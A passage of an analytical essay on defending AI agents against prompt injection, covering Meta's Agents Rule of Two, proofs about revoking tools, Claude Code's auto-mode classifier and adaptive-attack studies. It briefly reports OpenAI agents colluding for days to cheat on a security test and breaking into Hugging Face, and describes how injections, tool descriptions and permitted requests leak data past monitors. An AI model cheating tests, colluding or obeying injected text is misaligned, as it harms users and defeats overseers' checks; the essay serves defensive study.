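| Have the user approve a tool's next use, whatever it sends | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Allow requests only to a listed address | Prevented in the two attacks modelled | Not prevented |

The result for early revocation is the most general, since it holds for every plan and any text the model obeys, provided that each injection produces a single tool call and the attacker fixes in advance when the model will obey. Late revocation fails because the injected call can happen before the tools are revoked. Restoring tools too early fails, as it did in the analyst's session, because the hostile text is still there when the tools come back.

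Approval works only if it is specific. Suppose the user approves a reply and the monitor then permits one outgoing message of any kind. An injection can make the agent use that permission to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the user's actual reply. If the monitor permits only the exact message the user approved, nothing else can go out. An attacker who can see when the message leaves may still learn whether it matches the private data. The proof also takes the approval as given, so it doesn't cover whether the user read the message carefully.

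An allow-list has a different weakness. An injection can still trigger a request to the one permitted address. That request carries no private data, but the user never asked for it. Dongol also shows that a more sophisticated injection can leak a single fact by whether the permitted request arrives.

In one of the failures, the agent follows the order Meta recommends for its one-way switch. It reads an untrustworthy email, loses its ability to send, and then opens a secret. The secret stays safe, but before the switch an injection can send out anything private already in the agent's memory. Meta's sequence therefore protects the user only if the first stage really is [AC], with nothing private in memory. The user's request may break that condition, for example if the analyst reveals the company's plans to the agent while explaining why the comparison matters.

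Dongol's two papers test mechanisms that Meta's rule relies on, but they don't prove the rule as a whole, and neither mentions it or the lethal trifecta. The closest they come is a small example of an agent that holds a private account number. The agent is secure if it can only read the inbox ([AB]) or only fetch web pages ([BC]), but it leaks the number if it has both tools.

The proofs also apply only when the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrustworthy, which excludes a large class of agents. For example, a coding agent that decides what to do after each test result has no fixed plan, so there is no reference to compare it with. The first paper's model also excludes tools whose answers depend on the agent's request, such as a search engine the attacker controls.

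Early revocation can also block legitimate work. In Dongol's model of the GitHub attack that led Willison to name the trifecta, it stops the injected pull request but would also stop a legitimate one. In a banking example, revoking the payment tool after the agent reads a bill prevents the fraud but leaves the bill unpaid. A list of approved payees is less disruptive, but an injection could still make the agent pay one of them twice. Developers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job, because a monitor that refuses everything would pass the security test.

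### What [BC] takes for granted

A [BC] agent can use sensitive systems and act without asking, so its safety depends on whether everything it reads is trustworthy. A list of trusted colleagues isn't enough to ensure that. Dongol notes that a calendar isn't a trusted source if outsiders can send invitations to it. The descriptions of an agent's tools can also contain attacks. In one reported case, the description from a malicious tool server made an agent hand over the user's private login key. A developer might have counted that agent as [BC] because it read no web pages or email.

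A model can cause harm even when all its inputs are clean. Meta's rule doesn't protect against this, so a [BC] agent is safe only if its model does no serious harm without an injection. Dongol's test for unwanted actions has a similar limit. An agent that always pays the wrong person as well as the right one, whatever the invoice says, passes the test because the attacker had no influence on the mistake.

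*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August investigation by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI's agents had worked together for days to cheat on a security test, during the incident in which they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This case is outside the rule's scope because no outside attacker was directing the agents.

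*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore recommends treating the model as untrusted, whether its behaviour comes from an injection, a mistake or a goal its developers never intended. Software outside the model should check every action against an explicit policy, which may have to change as the agent's task develops.

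## Can products keep to the rule, and do stronger models make it unnecessary?

Many of the agents people most want need all three of Meta's properties. Email-Bot needs them to answer strangers without asking its owner, and a coding agent needs them to read other people's software on the internet, work on private source code and publish changes. Developers can fit both into the Agents Rule of Two, but the agent then either does less or keeps stopping to ask for permission. In a talk in autumn 2025, Willison described both the "enormous value" he got from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible and how much the risks worried him.

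Meta allows all three under supervision, but the protection then depends on how carefully a person reads each request.

### What people approve

Some of the best evidence comes from Claude Code, which used to ask users by default before running commands that might do damage. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

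Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study that compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding exercise in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run in either case.

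Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it let through, and 110 got past both. The share of dangerous commands that testers refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it published the study to explain why it was changing the default. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. But records of real use also support the result. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably for safe commands, but 62% of users have at some point bypassed the permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

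Users look harder at some approval requests than at others. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may just dislike those plans, so the figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but it suggests that an agent gets more attention if it asks rarely and about things its owner cares about. Meta's travel assistant, which asks before it pays for a hotel, therefore probably gets more careful review than a coding agent that asks about dozens of commands a day. Dongol's proofs that approving an exact call is safe take the approval as given, but in Anthropic's study most approvals of the dangerous command gave very little protection.

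### Restricting one property instead

A product can use software to restrict one of the three properties instead of relying on approval. OpenAI did this with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June. The setting mainly restricts [C]. ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of live ones, so browsing sends no live requests outside the network OpenAI controls, and an attacker's website receives nothing. On personal accounts, the setting also blocks connected apps from making changes that conflict with its protections.

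Injected text can still reach the model. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, a malicious instruction in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer, and data could leak through apps the user has enabled or through techniques nobody has found yet. The setting also does not change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Willison liked Lockdown Mode because its limits are deterministic and don't depend on another AI system that an attacker could fool. He also noted that its existence implies ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't robustly protect users against a determined attacker trying to steal their data. OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode, which turns off agent mode and deep research entirely. So OpenAI can offer a version of ChatGPT that comes close to the rule, but only by removing the feature that makes ChatGPT an agent.

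Anthropic chose a narrower restriction for Claude's web access. According to its developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, Claude may not construct web addresses. It can open an address that the user typed or its search tool returned, so an attacker can't simply tell it to add private data to the end of an address and visit the result. In July 2026 Willison reported that a researcher had found a gap in this restriction and that Anthropic had closed it. Claude remains far more useful than it would be without live web pages, but the protection works only if Anthropic has thought of every way data could leak. Anthropic advises developers in its documentation to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

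Other products restrict [B]. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a logged-out mode, in which the agent acts on websites without the user's accounts. Willison called this "very smart". OpenAI also added a watch mode for sensitive sites where the user is logged in, which is meant to pause the agent when the user switches to another tab. When Willison tried it on GitHub and an online bank in October 2025, the agent kept working after he switched tabs.

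### The evidence when the rule appeared

Nobody would need these restrictions if models could reliably refuse injected instructions, and Meta's rule applies only until they can. When Meta published the rule, there was strong evidence that they couldn't. Three weeks earlier, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had tested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user rather than a third party tries to get round a model's safeguards.

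Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker keeps revising in response to the defence. These succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested only a fixed collection of known attacks, or automated attacks not tailored to the defence. One defence that had let through 2% of a standard set of attacks let through 96% of the adaptive ones. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 participants together succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated.

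Prompt Guard, the filter that Meta recommends alongside its rule, was among the 12, and adaptive attacks got past it more than 90% of the time. These results are a good reason for Meta to have set a limit that holds when the filter fails. Nasr and colleagues still thought such filters worth having, because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. They hoped that better testing would lead to reliable defences, though Willison didn't expect any soon.

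### Have newer models caught up?

Since then, developers have trained the models themselves to resist attacks. In March 2026, *Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) described a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, none of which was immune. By June, results had begun to improve. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all of them failed. Willison thought the labs' training was making these attacks much harder, but wrote that 6,000 failures offered "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated approach.

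The strongest evidence for the newer models is a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and published with its study of the paid testers. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which a successful injection would cause irreversible harm, such as data theft or fraud, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with Codex's own automatic review, 5.83% succeeded. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of the review, which could change the result.

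Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 720 attempts were for each Claude model or for all three together, but the percentages fit 720 each. Without screening, the average success rate across the Claude models was 0.09%, which matches 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. If there had been only 720 attempts in total, a single success would have given a rate of 0.14%.

If we count the 72 scenarios as independent trials that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)⁷². That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.1%, so the 720 failures rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. Counting all 720 attempts separately would lower the bound to about 0.42%, but ten runs of the same scenario aren't independent, since an attack that fails once against a model will probably fail again. Testing three models doesn't lower the bound, because they all faced the same 72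 scenarios.

The difference matters when an attacker can keep trying. A filter that misses 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of letting at least one of 100 through. At 0.42% the chance is 34%, and at 4.1% it is 98%. The 0.42% and 4.1% figures are the worst rates that fit the data. The true rate may be much lower, but a test of this size can't establish that.

The arithmetic also holds only if future attacks resemble the ones tested, and a determined attacker's won't. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and used them unchanged on the newer ones, so they weren't adaptive attacks of the kind that broke the 12 defences in 2025. And since the attacks almost never worked on the Claude models even without screening, the test provides a good deal of evidence about how those models handle such attacks but very little about what auto mode adds.

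Another Anthropic test measured the classifier more directly. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic saw some of these attacks and strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test set stayed hidden from Anthropic, which makes the improvement more convincing. Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points, so the classifier should miss a smaller share of attacks in ordinary use.

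### Independent tests

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, tested one of the same models, Claude Sonnet 5, with attacks that adapt. The researchers, several of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, collected injections mostly from live websites and set seven models 1,024 browsing tasks. They tried the original injection first. If it failed, other models rewrote it using the target's response, for up to 64 attempts in all. These are the success rates for four of the seven:

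| Target | Original injection | After up to 64 attempts | Aimed at the agent's answer | Aimed at changing state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 93% | 97% | 84% |

The last two columns break down the adapted attacks by their goal. Sonnet 5 did best, and most of the successful attacks on it only changed what it told the user, which Meta counts as a less serious outcome. Still, 8% is a high rate if the change is a payment. Chen and colleagues tested the model without auto mode, which might have stopped some of these actions, so their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. But it shows that Sonnet 5 can't be relied on to refuse injections by itself, and that a low score against fixed attacks is weak evidence of how a model will do against a persistent attacker.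 Before the attacks adapted, GPT-5.5 had the lowest attack success rate of the seven models.

In *SIR* (2026), an automated attacker that learned from its own failures succeeded 54% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 24% of the time against the newer Opus 4.8 when the models were operating a computer. Opus 4.6 had withstood Irarrázaval's 6,000 emails. The tasks were different, but Willison's caution about those emails looks justified.

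Google DeepMind researchers reached a similar conclusion about their own models in November. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents work together on each attack and share what they learned. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attacks in 87% of 100 scenarios when the attackers had 150 tries, and in 66% when they had up to 320. The injections asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a request to book a tutor, so a model couldn't resist them just by recognising that an action was dangerous. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model, and they didn't test Claude.

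The attacker's ability made a large difference. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack from three weaker Gemini models within 150 tries, but attacking agents that ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13% of the scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues write that human testers had almost stopped finding successful attacks on the Gemini models by autumn 2026. If attackers improve along with the models they attack, passing a test today may mean less in a year. Developers who use a weaker model also can't assume it will resist attacks as well as the best one. Three leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each resisted attacks in only 1% of the scenarios at the full budget.

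Some recent results are better. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026), Claude Code running Opus 5.5 completed all 288 test runs without an unauthorised action, although the researchers had written the attacks in advance. But an attacker who can't steal from a resistant agent can still stop it from working. In *Conartist* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed only 42% of its tasks overall, and none when the injections were blatant, because it tended to stop when it saw something suspicious.

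### Does automated screening count as supervision?

Some people at Anthropic think they have largely dealt with the problem. Shortly before the company published its tests, Cat Wu said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", and Thariq Shihipar later joked that the article should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison replied on 8 August that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve each action in turn. But auto mode had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and he couldn't see how any version of it would stop an agent from installing a malicious software package that looked like a normal part of the job. He preferred to find productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

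Later that month Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, got Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code in 60 to 80% of a small number of trials, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. By Rehberger's account, Anthropic told him that auto mode is a best-effort convenience and "not a security guarantee". Willison agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed hidden instructions. The attack therefore doesn't refute the claim that the newest models resist injections, but the distinction makes little difference to the user, because the attacker's code runs either way. Both Willison and Rehberger concluded that people should run such agents in a sandbox with limited network access.

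Part of this dispute is over what Meta's rule already permits. An agent with all three properties needs human approval or "another reliable means of validation", but Meta doesn't define "reliable". A coding agent that reads the web, holds private code and publishes changes can work unattended under the rule only if auto mode is reliable enough.

Auto mode caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and it didn't get worse as the session went on. Meta accepts human approval, so it would be odd to reject a check that works much better than a tired person clicking through requests. But the comparison mostly shows how weak routine approval is. Meta wanted a limit that would hold however an attacker worded the injection, and a classifier with a 7% miss rate doesn't provide one. The evidence supports replacing constant permission requests with auto mode, but it doesn't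 yet support giving an agent all three properties because auto mode is on.

Users may not notice the distinction. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.
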